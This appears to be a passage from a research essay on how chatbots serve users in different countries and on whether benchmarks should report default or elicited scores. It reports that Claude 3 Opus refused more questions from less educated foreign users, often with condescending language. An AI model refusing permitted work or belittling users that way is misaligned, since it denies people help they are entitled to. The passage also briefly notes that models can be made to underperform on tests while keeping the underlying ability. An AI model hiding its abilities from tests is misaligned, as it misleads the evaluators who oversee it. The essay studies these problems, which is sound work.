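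Having to use English at all may be a larger burden. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) analysed 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot that took place in 227 countries and territories from April to September 2024. In Africa and Asia, the share of users who wrote mostly in English tended to be higher than the estimated share of the population who knew English. In Europe and the Americas, it was generally lower.

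People used languages other than English more when models performed well in them. Across 15 models, the average score on a knowledge test was 64.6% for languages of Europe and the Americas, 58.1% for those of Asia and Oceania, and 41.3% for African languages. Poor performance may have led people to use English, but early users were also probably more educated than the people around them and more likely to know English. The most common use in most countries was schoolwork, which is often in English. Models have improved in many languages since 2024.

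When the Kenyan asks the tax question in English, the language also gives the model no clue that it concerns Kenya, whereas Swahili would at least hint at East Africa.

### When disclosure makes the answer worse

Adding personal background can also lower the quality of an answer. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short biographies before multiple-choice questions about school science and common misconceptions. The biographies varied the person's education, English proficiency and country. This background was irrelevant to nearly all the questions, so a good model should have given the same answers regardless of the biography.

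The effect was largest for Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024:

| Biography | Science (%) | Misconceptions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 78.2 |
| American, highly educated | 94.1 | 76.5 |
| Iranian, highly educated | 94.8 | 77.4 |
| American, less educated | 91.7 | 74.1 |
| Iranian, less educated | 69.3 | 66.2 |

Without a biography, the model answered most of these questions correctly, so it had the knowledge. Some of the drop in accuracy with a biography came from refusals. Across the experiments, Claude declined 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% without a biography. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in 44% of its refusals to less educated users.

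The other two models behaved differently. With the same biographies, GPT-4 stayed within 2 points of its usual score. With another set of biographies, its science score fell 2 to 3 points for less educated people, whether they were American, Iranian or Chinese. Llama 3 8B lost at least 11 points on science with every biography in the table, including the one for a highly educated American, but its score on misconceptions went up. The biographies may simply have distracted this small model.

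Reusens and colleagues found that three of the five models they tested did significantly better for native speakers on tasks with a right answer. All five did significantly better for native speakers when the researchers truthfully told the models whether the writer was one.

These results may not apply directly to people who name their country. GPT-4 wrote or adapted the biographies of less educated people, and may have produced caricatures. Few users begin a science question with their biography, although a chatbot's memory feature can supply similar details. The biographies also couldn't improve the answers, whereas the tax question can't be answered properly without knowing the country. Adding "in Kenya" specifies the subject of the question without describing the user, so it probably carries less risk than a biography.

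Users asking about health, family or religion often have to reveal more than a place name. The extra detail may get them a more suitable answer, but it also risks a worse or more stereotyped one and a loss of privacy. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which examines conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, warns that legal protection for intimate disclosures is weakest in the markets where it matters most, just as chatbots begin to carry advertising. The study leaves open whether disclosure improves the help these users receive.

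### Education or region?

Education may matter more than where a person lives. Claude 3 Opus scored only a little lower when the user was a highly educated Iranian rather than a highly educated American. There was almost no difference with the biographies in the table. With a second set, adapted from those of real doctoral students, the model scored 2 to 4 points lower for Iranians on science and 5 to 6 points lower on misconceptions. In the table, compared with its science score for a highly educated American, the model scored about 2 points lower for a less educated American but 25 points lower for a less educated Iranian, far more than the separate differences for education and nationality would suggest. An average for all Iranians wouldn't show this. The biographies of less educated foreigners may also have differed in how good their English seemed, so nationality didn't necessarily cause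 the drop.

In *Economic primitives*, a report from January, Anthropic (2026) had Claude estimate how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand each user's prompts and each of its own responses in a million conversations from November 2025. The average estimates for prompts and responses had a correlation of 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across 50 American states. Anthropic took this as a sign that how people prompt determines how effective Claude can be.

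But the years of schooling needed to understand an answer don't measure how good it is. A confusing reply to a simple question may take more schooling to understand than a clear one. Users may even want replies that match their level.

The correlation could also arise simply because people in different countries ask about different things. Anthropic's figures for two kinds of request make this easy to check. For software development, prompts and responses both needed about 13.8 years of schooling, and Claude judged 61% of conversations successful. For managing everyday life, the figures were a little over 9 years and 78%. Suppose that two invented countries use Claude only for these purposes:

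| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Software requests (%) | 80 | 20 |
| Everyday requests (%) | 20 | 80 |
| Average schooling needed, prompts and responses (years) | 12.9 | 10.2 |
| Successful conversations (%) | 64 | 75 |

Across many such countries, how advanced the prompts are would correlate almost perfectly with how advanced the responses are, even if every user got the same quality of answer to the same question. The country with the more advanced prompts would also have the lower success rate. Anthropic found this negative relationship between countries and suggests that educated populations may attempt harder tasks. The correlation between prompts and responses is therefore not evidence that less educated users get worse answers.

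In the formula for the burden, where a person lives mainly affects *p*, how often the default assumes the wrong place. Education and prompting skill mainly affect *q*, how many errors the person notices, and *c*, the effort of correcting them. An engineer in Nairobi may therefore have a smaller total burden than an American who left school early and struggles with prompting. But if two people are equally skilled, the one whose surroundings match the default less often still has more to correct.

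The objection about education is therefore partly right. Some non-Western users are no worse off than some Western ones, but where a user lives may still add a separate burden. People with little schooling in poorly represented countries may have both problems.

### Could developers avoid the cost?

Every default suits some people better than others, so a developer can't remove the whole burden. If a chatbot in Kenya assumed that its users meant Kenya, visitors would have to correct it. If it asked everyone where they lived before answering, people whose questions didn't depend on location would lose time, and some would object to being asked.

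A product can reduce the part of the extra prompting work that comes from leaving out available information. In the writing experiment, the researchers knew which participants were Indian but deliberately didn't tell GPT-4o, so they could study its ordinary behaviour. In a preliminary check, GPT-4o gave Western suggestions by default but adapted once the text contained Indian details. A product that already had the user's country could presumably supply such a cue before the user began to type.

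Missing knowledge is harder to fix. Better data about Algeria or better performance in an African language may take a great deal of work, so how avoidable the burden is remains a matter of degree. Daepp and Slaughter warn against treating the dominance of English as a lack of skill among users, since this could suggest that users should learn a language the models handle well. They want developers and governments to improve the models' language abilities instead.

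### Is it unfair?

An unequal burden isn't necessarily unfair. A Kenyan may still be much better off with a free chatbot that needs an extra sentence of prompting than with no chatbot. The Indian participants in the writing experiment saved at least as much time as the Americans. A company might also reasonably put its largest group of paying customers first, as publishers and film studios do.

By contrast, Sen's approach judges fairness by what people can actually do with the product, and giving everyone access to the same model doesn't ensure that they can do the same things with it. People don't choose where they are born, and those poorly served by the defaults often have other disadvantages, such as expensive connections or weaker data protection. Extra prompting that would be a trivial burden on its own can matter more when added to these. People also have less freedom to go elsewhere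 if a school, clinic or government office makes a chatbot the main way to get help.

The charge of unfairness is weak for the colour of a pumpkin, where a mistake does no harm and adding one word to the prompt usually fixes it. It is much stronger when the subject is tax, medicine or law, the user is unlikely to notice the error, and the developer could easily tell the model the user's country. People who think fairness requires only a good enough service for everyone could accept large differences in effort as long as all users ended up with reliable answers, while people who object to any disadvantage that users didn't choose would object to smaller differences too. Experiments could measure the differences, but they can't settle which view of fairness is right.

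### What field studies have not yet measured

Some researchers have collected evidence from users themselves. *Behind India's ChatGPT Conversations* (2025) collected 238 prompts from people in India, exactly as typed, errors included, partly because surveys can miss the workarounds people develop when a model doesn't suit their culture. *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (2025) describes workshops with 108 people, 88 of them in Argentina and Peru. After a pilot, the researchers replaced the word "chatbot" with the Spanish for "virtual assistant" and added illustrations for people who found reading difficult.

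Prompt collections and workshops can reveal problems that a benchmark designer wouldn't think of. But a collection of prompts from one country can't show whether people elsewhere would have needed fewer words, and workshops record what people think about a chatbot, not how much work it takes to use. *How People Use ChatGPT* covers four countries and can show that people ask about health, but not whether the answers were accurate or helpful.

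The central claim, that some users need more steps than others to get equally good answers, has not been tested directly. Studies have shown that models' default answers lean towards some places, that cues in the prompt help, and that prompting skill varies, though the evidence on skill comes mostly from Americans. None followed comparable people in different countries from their first question to a correct answer.

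Researchers could test this directly by recruiting people with similar education in Nairobi, Dhaka and Ohio and having them ask about tax, health and food where they live. They would record whether the first answer fitted the place and, if it didn't, whether the person noticed. They would also count the extra messages and minutes and check whether the final answer was right. Some participants would need to ask in their own language and others in English, to separate the effect of place from that of language. The share of errors that people notice may be the most important result. In the invented example at the start, lowering that share from eight in ten to two in ten nearly quadrupled the total burden, even though the user spent less time on prompting.

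## Should evaluations report default or elicited performance?

Readers of a benchmark score usually can't tell how much work went into the prompts. If the evaluators put "I live in Kenya" before every question, the score shows how well the model can answer Kenyans, but its answers may be much worse when Kenyans ask in their own words. Some evaluators want to report the higher, elicited score, some the lower, default score, and some both.

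### The case for elicited scores

Elicited scores matter most in evaluations of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A low score on plain questions isn't very reassuring, because a determined person would try many prompts, add tools and perhaps retrain the model.

METR (2024), an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, gives three reasons for measuring what a model can do after some improvement. First, someone may steal the model or its developer may release it, and other people can then modify it. Second, even if the model stays secure, many users will try to get more out of it, and it is hard to predict how much clever prompts and tools will help them. Finally, a developer could alter a model to fail a test's specific tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability, and evaluators are less likely to be fooled by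 this if they try to bring the ability out.

The AI Security Institute reports that elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. It also notes that malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to compute, so a test of what a lone amateur could do needs less elicitation effort than a test of what a well-funded group could do.

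The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) turns this idea into a commitment for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI). Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show they comply with the European Union's AI Act. The Commission was due to begin enforcing the relevant rules on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

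Signatories of the Code must use methods that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation". They must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario" and "match the expected use context". The Code's example of a use context is the scaffolding and tools a model will have in real products, not how ordinary people word their questions. The four risks it specifies are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A developer could probably meet the elicitation requirement without measuring how well its model answers a Kenyan's tax question.

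Rules that suit these risks can be quite wrong for everyday use. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) mentions weapons-related tests with "pass@5" results, which count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. That is a reasonable way to measure the risk from an attacker who can check each attempt and try again, but not how well a model serves a patient who gets five different answers and has no way to tell which one is right.

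METR's guidelines go further in removing the failures that ordinary users see. They separate real limits on ability from "spurious" failures, which are easy to fix. Spurious failures include refusals and mistakes caused by a missing fact that the evaluator could add to every prompt, such as today's date. They also include marks lost for a reasonable interpretation of ambiguous instructions. Evaluators may fix such a failure and rerun the task, or count the run as a success.

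GPT-4o's orange pumpkin would probably count as spurious on both grounds, because an evaluator could name the country in every prompt and the answer "orange" came from a reasonable reading of the question. Discounting such errors makes sense in a test for dangerous abilities, but in a test of a consumer chatbot it would remove the errors that burden users. METR describes the guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation with them.

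### The case for default scores

Most people who choose a chatbot want to know how well it will answer them, not how well it would answer an expert. For questions about culture, Veselovsky and colleagues argue that prompts that name the country measure a model's capability, while prompts that only use the local language are closer to what real users write. They warn that results from the many cultural benchmarks that name the country may not carry over to ordinary use.

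A score reached with expert prompts also hides the prompting burden. Two models could both score 90% on such a test even if one needed no help and the other needed a carefully worded cue for every question.

The best evidence that a model's own score can mislead comes from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student suddenly getting a severe headache at the cinema. For each, they agreed on the right course of action, using a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

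The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. All participants imagined having the symptoms, chose a course of action and listed the conditions they had considered. Each group provided 600 responses between August and October 2024. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

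| | Named a relevant condition (%) | Chose the right action (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9 | 56.3 |
| People using the models | under 34.5 | under 44.2 |

People who used a model chose the right action about as often as the control group, but they were worse at identifying conditions. The control group's odds of identifying them correctly were 1.76 times as high as the model users' odds.

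Some of the loss happened because users gave the models too little information. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out part of what the model needed, and only 7 of those users mentioned more symptoms later. Across all conversations, the three models mentioned a relevant condition 66 to 73% of the time.

The rest of the loss came when users decided which conditions to write down. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant, and the conditions users listed were hardly more likely to be relevant. Users also listed an average of only 1.33 conditions, which gave them fewer chances to include a relevant one.

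The closest figure here to default performance is the models' average rate of about 69% for mentioning a relevant condition in conversation, which is 26 points below their rate when given the full scenario. The rate for people's final answers was at least another 34 points lower, and even a good measure of default performance would have missed that second drop.

Tests without human participants didn't predict these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario while the people using it scored under 20%. When a language model played the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their scores on each scenario were unrelated to people's scores.

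The participants were acting, so they may have cared less about the outcome than people who are ill. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms, though Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether stronger models would help real users or only widen the gap. Because all the participants lived in the United Kingdom, the trial can't show how results differ between countries. In one conversation, though, a model made the familiar mistake of giving information for the wrong country, recommending both part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

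### Why one score can't do both jobs

These two cases mostly don't conflict, because elicited and default scores measure different things. Which score matters more for safety depends on how the harm would happen. A default score may be far too low if the danger is that a skilled person will misuse the model, while an elicited score may be far too reassuring about the risk of ordinary people getting bad medical advice.

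When a model serves a place poorly, comparing the two scores also helps show whether it lacks local facts or just needs to be told the country.

Evaluators should publish both default and elicited scores for products that the general public uses. One objection is that developers will advertise whichever score is more flattering. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, is more impressive than its result with the standard harness. But developers can choose the flattering score anyway, and readers are more likely to notice if the other is published beside it. For tests of weapons-related abilities, the elicited score matters most, and a default score adds little.

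### Maximum, average and combined scores

Evaluators who test a model with many prompts have to summarise the results somehow. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, ran 20 models on 39 tasks with many wordings of each task's instructions, often around 200. They argue that the right summary depends on who will use it, and they propose three. If *s*ᵢ is the model's score with wording *i*, and there are *n* wordings, then:

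Maximum = the largest *s*ᵢ

Average = (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

Combined = maximum × [1 − (maximum − average)]

In one task, models had to say which of two words rhymed with a third. The best wording gave Falcon-Instruct 7B, a small open-weight model, a score of 0.74, but its average was only 0.17. The difference is 0.57, so the combined score is 0.74 × (1 − 0.57) = 0.32. An invented model that is steadier but has a lower maximum does much better on the combined score:

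| Model | Maximum | Average | 1 − difference | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Instruct 7B | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Invented steadier model | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.54 |

Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the maximum to companies that put each user's text into a fixed set of instructions, since their engineers can find the best wording once and keep it. They advise checking that wording on new examples, in case it only happened to suit the old ones. The average suits developers presenting a new model, because it shows how well the model copes with different wordings. The combined score is meant for choosing a model to run a general chatbot or a platform with many uses, where both the best and the typical result matter.

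However, the combined score can fall when a model's best wording works better. With the average fixed at 0.17, the score peaks when the maximum is 0.585 and then falls as the maximum rises. Falcon would get 0.34 instead of 0.32 if its best wording worked less well. Anyone who can choose the wording would be wrong to prefer that weaker version, so the combined score shouldn't replace the average and the maximum.

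Falcon's average of 0.17 also needs careful interpretation. Guessing between two words would score about 0.50, so the lower score suggests that the model often failed to give an answer the scoring software could recognise. Hua and colleagues found that this kind of failure can greatly exaggerate a model's sensitivity to wording. A person might have understood many of the answers that a program requiring a single word would reject.

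This average does not measure default performance either. Software wrote most of the wordings, and each counted equally, no matter how likely a real person would be to use it. A default score would require wordings from users, weighted by how often they use them.

A benchmark's standard prompt may work better than the prompts most people write. In a small test of four early OpenAI models, up to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the original instructions beat the estimated average of the other wordings in 72.5% of cases. Those models are out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but evaluators shouldn't assume that a benchmark's plain prompt is typical.

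### Good runs and bad runs

Even when the request is fixed, a model can answer well one time and badly the next. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured this variation when users reveal what they want bit by bit. In one of their problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the multi-message version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then supplies the other facts one at a time.

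The researchers took 600 such requests from six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarising documents. They tested 15 models, among them GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran each request ten times in each format. GPT-4o mini played the user. If *S* is the set of scores from the ten runs of one request, then:

Aptitude = 90th percentile of *S*

Unreliability = 90th percentile of *S* − 10th percentile of *S*

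Aptitude is roughly how well the model does in a good run, and unreliability is the difference between a good run and a bad one. When the information arrived over several messages, average performance fell by 39% compared with giving everything at once. Aptitude fell by only 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%, so most of the loss came from bad runs getting worse. Models tended to guess at missing details, offer a full answer too early and then stick to it.

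A user who knows about this problem can avoid much of it. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0% when it received the original request and 59.1% when the information came in pieces over several messages. The score rose to 76.6% if the user restated everything in one last message, and to 90.9% if the user put all the pieces into a single message at the start. But people who are still working out what they want can't give all the information at the start, and others may not know that it helps.

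Aptitude differs from elicited performance because nobody makes any extra effort to get the better runs. It can also hide large differences between models. Suppose each run is marked right or wrong, and one model answers a question correctly in 2 runs out of 10 and another in 8 out of 10. Both have an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, although their averages are 20% and 80%. Evaluators need to report the average as well.

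Newer research shows why it helps to separate the two measures. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (September 2026) compares question answering with and without retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents for the model. Without retrieval, spreading a question over several messages lowered aptitude and left unreliability about the same. With retrieval, aptitude held up but unreliability rose sharply. The average score would fall in both cases, but only the systems with retrieval could still do as well as before on a good run.

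The effect may not last. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), further training largely closed this gap in five small open-weight models, though the test had only about 100 requests per task. Scores for default behaviour can go out of date quickly, so they need a date and the exact model version.

### When the ranking depends on the score

In an invented example, two models answer questions about tax, health and public services from users in Ohio and Nairobi, each asking about where they live. Three-quarters of the users are in Ohio. For the elicited scores, an engineer adds the user's location and adjusts the instructions.

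| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Default score, Ohio (%) | 74 | 84 |
| Default score, Nairobi (%) | 66 | 52 |
| Elicited score, Ohio (%) | 94 | 92 |
| Elicited score, Nairobi (%) | 90 | 84 |
| **Average elicited score (%)** | **93** | **90** |
| **Average default score (%)** | **72** | **76** |
| **Worst-group default score (%)** | **66** | **52** |

Model A has the higher elicited score and the higher default score for the worst-served group, while Model B has the higher average default score. A company with engineers who will write the prompts should prefer A. A company that offers the model without such prompts to this mix of users, and cares only about total correct answers, should prefer B. A public service that has to work acceptably for everyone would have a reason to choose A, even though the average user gets a worse answer.

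The average also depends on how many users come from each place. Model B leads only when more than about 58% of users are in Ohio. If the groups were equal in size, A would score 70% and B 68%. Developers who weight countries by their current number of users will give little weight to countries where few people use the product, perhaps because it works badly there.

An average gap can mislead in the same way. Model B has a larger gap than A in Nairobi, at 32 points against 24, but a smaller one in Ohio, at 8 against 20. Its average gap is also smaller, at 14 against 21, which could lead readers to conclude that B is the easier model to use without special prompting.

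Worst-group scores can also mislead, because chance makes a model look worse for some groups than it is. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% for each of 20 groups. If evaluators test 100 questions per group, the lowest of the 20 scores will typically be around 61%. With 1,000 questions per group, it will be around 67%. Evaluators should therefore report a margin of error for each group and retest the lowest-scoring group on new questions before concluding that the model serves it badly.

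### Whose prompts count as default?

A developer's conversation logs are an obvious source of prompts, since they contain what people really typed. But they include only people who still use the product. If Kenyans try a chatbot, get American answers and give up, their prompts disappear from later logs, and the average score may rise even though the model hasn't improved.

Records also often lack the information an evaluator needs to mark the answer. For example, an evaluator cannot tell whether "15 April" is the right reply to "When are tax returns due?" without knowing where the user lives. Some records include a location, but the user may be travelling, and using the location raises privacy concerns.

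Evaluators can avoid both problems by recruiting people and giving them something to find out, as Bean and colleagues did. Participants may copy the wording of their instructions, as probably happened in the study by Xue and colleagues, so an instruction such as "Find out when your tax return is due" is better than one that mentions Kenya. Paid online research participants may also be better with computers than their neighbours.

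A test for Kenya should also include prompts in English and Swahili, in roughly the proportions that Kenyans use them, and report the results for each language separately. The prompts should come from Kenyans, because a translation of an American's question keeps the American's choice of what to mention. Evaluations should report results for each country rather than a single score for "non-Western users".

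### What it would cost

To estimate a score of around 70% to within 5 points, evaluators need about 320 prompts from each group. Covering twenty countries with two languages each would require nearly 13,000 prompts. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25 for up to two conversations. At that rate, payments would total about £14,500, not counting recruitment fees or staff. Running the models is cheaper. Laban and colleagues estimate that they spent about $5,000 on more than 200,000 simulated conversations, or less than three cents each.

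Marking the answers may well be the largest expense. The medical trial needed seven doctors for only ten scenarios, and a test in twenty countries would need people who know each country's tax rules, health services and customs. These rules also change, so the answer key would need regular updates.

Evaluators can reuse the prompts on each new model, but only as first messages. If the model asks which country the user means, nobody can reply, and a crude scoring rule would mark this sensible question as a failure. A simulated user could answer, though the medical trial suggests that simulated users should not replace real ones. A reasonable compromise is to rerun recorded first messages on every new version and repeat the tests with people less often.

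Sampling the wordings can also save money. Mizrahi and colleagues estimated average performance across wordings by picking one at random for each question, which costs no more per run than an ordinary benchmark. They searched for the best wording by trying every wording on 10 questions, the best 100 on another 10, and the best 10 on the rest. With 175 wordings and 100 questions, this takes 3,550 answers instead of 17,500.

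### How developers could game the scores

A developer who wants to show that a model is safe benefits from a low score on dangerous abilities, and can get one by making little effort to elicit them. A developer who wants to advertise the model has the opposite incentive.

METR suggests that evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, another team would later try to beat that result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests related to chemical and biological weapons, requires developers to at least list the elicitation methods they used in each evaluation. Outsiders can then judge whether the effort was comparable to what a real attacker might make.

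Developers can inflate default scores by training the model on the test prompts or by merging a badly served country into a larger group. An independent evaluator could limit this by keeping some prompts secret, replacing them regularly and fixing the groups in advance. The evaluator should also test the public product with its normal system prompt. If the developer has added the user's country to that prompt, any resulting gain in the score reflects a real improvement for users.

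The gap between default and elicited scores is the easiest figure to manipulate, because a developer can shrink it by putting less effort into elicitation. In the invented example, if a careless engineer raised Model B's Nairobi score only to 64%, the gap would fall from 32 points to 12, but users there would be no better off. Evaluators should never publish the gap without both scores and a description of the effort used to elicit the higher one.

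### A format for publishing both

Evaluation reports often omit even basic details. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined academic papers that evaluate language models, drawing on a collection of 18,574. Only 18.4% of the full texts checked gave the date of the test, and only 21.2% of those about reasoning models stated whether reasoning was on or off. The paper proposes a 13-item checklist for reporting such information.

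*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) offers a template that comes close to what is needed. It lists the languages tested and has one column for results without worked examples in the prompt and another for results with other prompting methods. But the sample card for OLMo 2 7B fills in only one of these columns for each of its nine capability benchmarks, so readers can't calculate the gap between the two. Another card lists 63 languages for Qwen3-4B but gives no results by language.

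A more useful report would state where the prompts came from, how much effort went into the elicited score, and how each group fared. For Model B from the invented example, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Model B, version of 1 November 2026, tested 10–20 November, reasoning on, normal public system prompt |
| Task | Questions about tax, health and public services where the user lives |
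| Correct answers | Written by two local specialists per subject and checked against official sources |
| Prompt source | First messages from 500 adults in Ohio and 500 in Nairobi, all in English, with no advice on prompting |
| Effort budget for elicited score | User's location added, web search allowed, up to 20,000 tokens per answer, and two days of an engineer's time on 200 separate questions |
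| Limits on help | No prompt contained the answer, and nobody who knew it chose between outputs |
| Runs | Ten per prompt |

The results would follow in a second table:

| Group | Share of users (%) | Default (%) | Right in at least 9 of 10 runs, default (%) | Elicited (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 75 | 84 | 71 | 92 | 8 |
| Nairobi | 25 | 52 | 38 | 84 | 32 |
| All users | 100 | 76 | 63 | 90 | 14 |

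The column on repeated runs shows how many questions the model answers dependably, which is easier to interpret than a difference between percentiles. With 500 prompts per group, the margin of error on each default score is under 5 points, much smaller than the gap between the Ohio and Nairobi scores. These results cover only people who write in English, so prompts in Swahili would need their own row. If the evaluators also had people use the answers to make a decision, as in the medical trial, another column could show how often they decided correctly.

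## Moving the work from users to developers

If a chatbot serves users in Nairobi worse than users in Ohio, its developer can wait for users to learn to name their country or do some of that work for them. For example, a tenant who has moved out might ask a chatbot in Spanish how long the landlord has to return the deposit, without saying where the flat is. The limit is 21 days in California, while in Spain the landlord starts to owe interest after a month. Spanish is also the main language of nearly 20 other countries, each with its own rules.

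The developer has five main options:

| Method | What happens to the question | What the tenant still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | The chatbot asks where the flat is | Reply |
| Cover several places | The answer gives the rules for, say, Spain, Mexico and California | Find the right rule, if it is there |
| Infer the place | The chatbot guesses from the language or account data | Notice a wrong guess |
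| Rewrite the prompt | Software adds "in Mexico" before the model receives the question | Notice a wrong addition, perhaps without seeing it |
| Change the model | Training or steering ties its answers more closely to places | Often, still supply the place |

### What models assume now

The closest test to this example compared English with Chinese. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek, 60 short topics such as unemployment insurance, with no country named. An annotator who reads both languages then recorded which country's rules each response used. These are the results for all seven models together:

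| Rules used | English (%) | Chinese (%) | English, one answer required (%) | Chinese, one answer required (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24 | 1 | 75 | 2 |
| China | 4 | 51 | 1 | 53 |
| Another single place | 1 | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Several places | 46 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| No particular place | 25 | 35 | 8 | 43 |

In English, the models often covered several countries unless the system prompt required a single answer. In Chinese, about half of the responses used China's rules with or without that requirement. All seven models leaned towards American rules in English and Chinese rules in Chinese, so they already treat language as a clue to location. That helps someone in Shanghai but misleads a Chinese speaker who rents in Toronto.

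Spanish is a weaker clue, because even a model that made full use of the clue would have some 20 countries to choose from. The topics were also bare phrases, while a real question may contain other hints, such as a currency or a local word for "flat".

Web search doesn't solve the problem. *WildSEEK* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on real questions in English about subjects such as health, money and law. The share of answers that wrongly assumed an American setting rose from about 9% without search to 13% with it. A model can use search to find California's current rule on deposits, but the results won't show that the user's flat is in Madrid.

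### When to ask

A chatbot that asked for a location before every answer would be tiresome, so it needs a way to recognise questions whose answers depend on place. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, sorts its items by whether people in several regions could ask the same question and get different correct answers because local rules differ. A chatbot could use the same test. It would pick out the deposit question and questions about speed limits and voting, but not one about the capital of Peru. It would also miss a question about the colour of a pumpkin, since no rule governs that, so a chatbot would need a broader version that covers customs and everyday facts.

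Even when the place matters, asking is worthwhile only if:

chance of assuming the wrong place × harm from the wrong answer > cost of the question

Suppose answering the chatbot's question takes the tenant ten seconds and believing the wrong deadline wastes an hour. The chatbot should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is more than 1 in 360. If a mistake about a pumpkin wastes only ten seconds, asking is never worth it.

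Deciding whether to ask for a user's location is easy for a product that handles only legal questions. *Intelligent Legal Assistant* (Yao, 2025) describes a system that has users select their location before it answers. A general chatbot has to decide separately for each question, and Wang and Suresh warn that asking often could burden newcomers who don't yet know a country's legal terms. A newcomer can easily say which country a flat is in, but may not know whether it is a protected tenancy.

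### VagueBench

Current models seldom ask users for missing information. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) introduced VagueBench, a benchmark that measures whether models notice such gaps. The researchers selected 4,930 self-contained requests from over 100,000 that people had typed into a commercial assistant. Language models labelled the goals and details in each request, then wrote two vaguer versions. For example, one original request is to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications. The first vaguer version omits the goal, asking the model to "work on" the article with the same bullet points and focus. The vaguest version asks only for help working on the article.

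A second model plays the user. It has the full request but reveals a hidden goal or detail only when the tested model asks a question that matches it. The conversation ends when the model answers, when nothing is left to reveal, or after ten turns. VagueBench scores three things:

- **Asking:** how often the model's first response is a question.
- **Efficiency:** the number of hidden items recovered, divided by the number of turns spent asking.
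- **Coverage:** how well the final answer fits the full request. With *P* as precision, which falls when the answer contains unsupported assumptions, and *R* as recall, which falls when it leaves out something the user wanted, coverage is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The test set has 250 requests in three versions each. This table shows how often models asked:

| Model | Goal hidden (%) | Goal and details hidden (%) | Complete request (%) |
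|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6 | 10.8 | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8 | 8.4 | not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4 | 3.6 | not reported |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen, prompted to ask | 38.4 | 47.2 | 42.8 |
| Qwen, trained to ask | 88.4 | 91.2 | 5.2 |

None of the seven untrained models asked for clarification on more than 11% of the vague requests. Not asking is sometimes reasonable when only the goal is hidden, because most people would guess that someone who wants five bullet points about an article wants a summary. It is harder to defend when the details are missing too.

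A system prompt that encouraged questions made Qwen ask far more often. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model already had the ability to ask but that its training had suppressed it. The last column shows that the prompted model asked roughly as often when nothing was missing as when something was, which supports the narrower conclusion that the prompt made it more willing to ask but no better at judging when to.

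Training did improve its judgement. For each point in a practice conversation, a stronger model proposed several questions and the simulated user answered them, which produced a map of possible conversations. Each question then received a reward:

reward = average result of the conversations that followed + bonus for items recovered at once

The result of a conversation is its final coverage minus a small penalty for each turn. The researchers compared each reward with those of the other questions at the same point:

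advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the chatbot could ask the tenant where the flat is, how large the deposit was, or whether the flat had a balcony, and these questions earn rewards of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Their advantages are about 1.2, 0 and −1.2, so training makes the first question more likely relative to the others.

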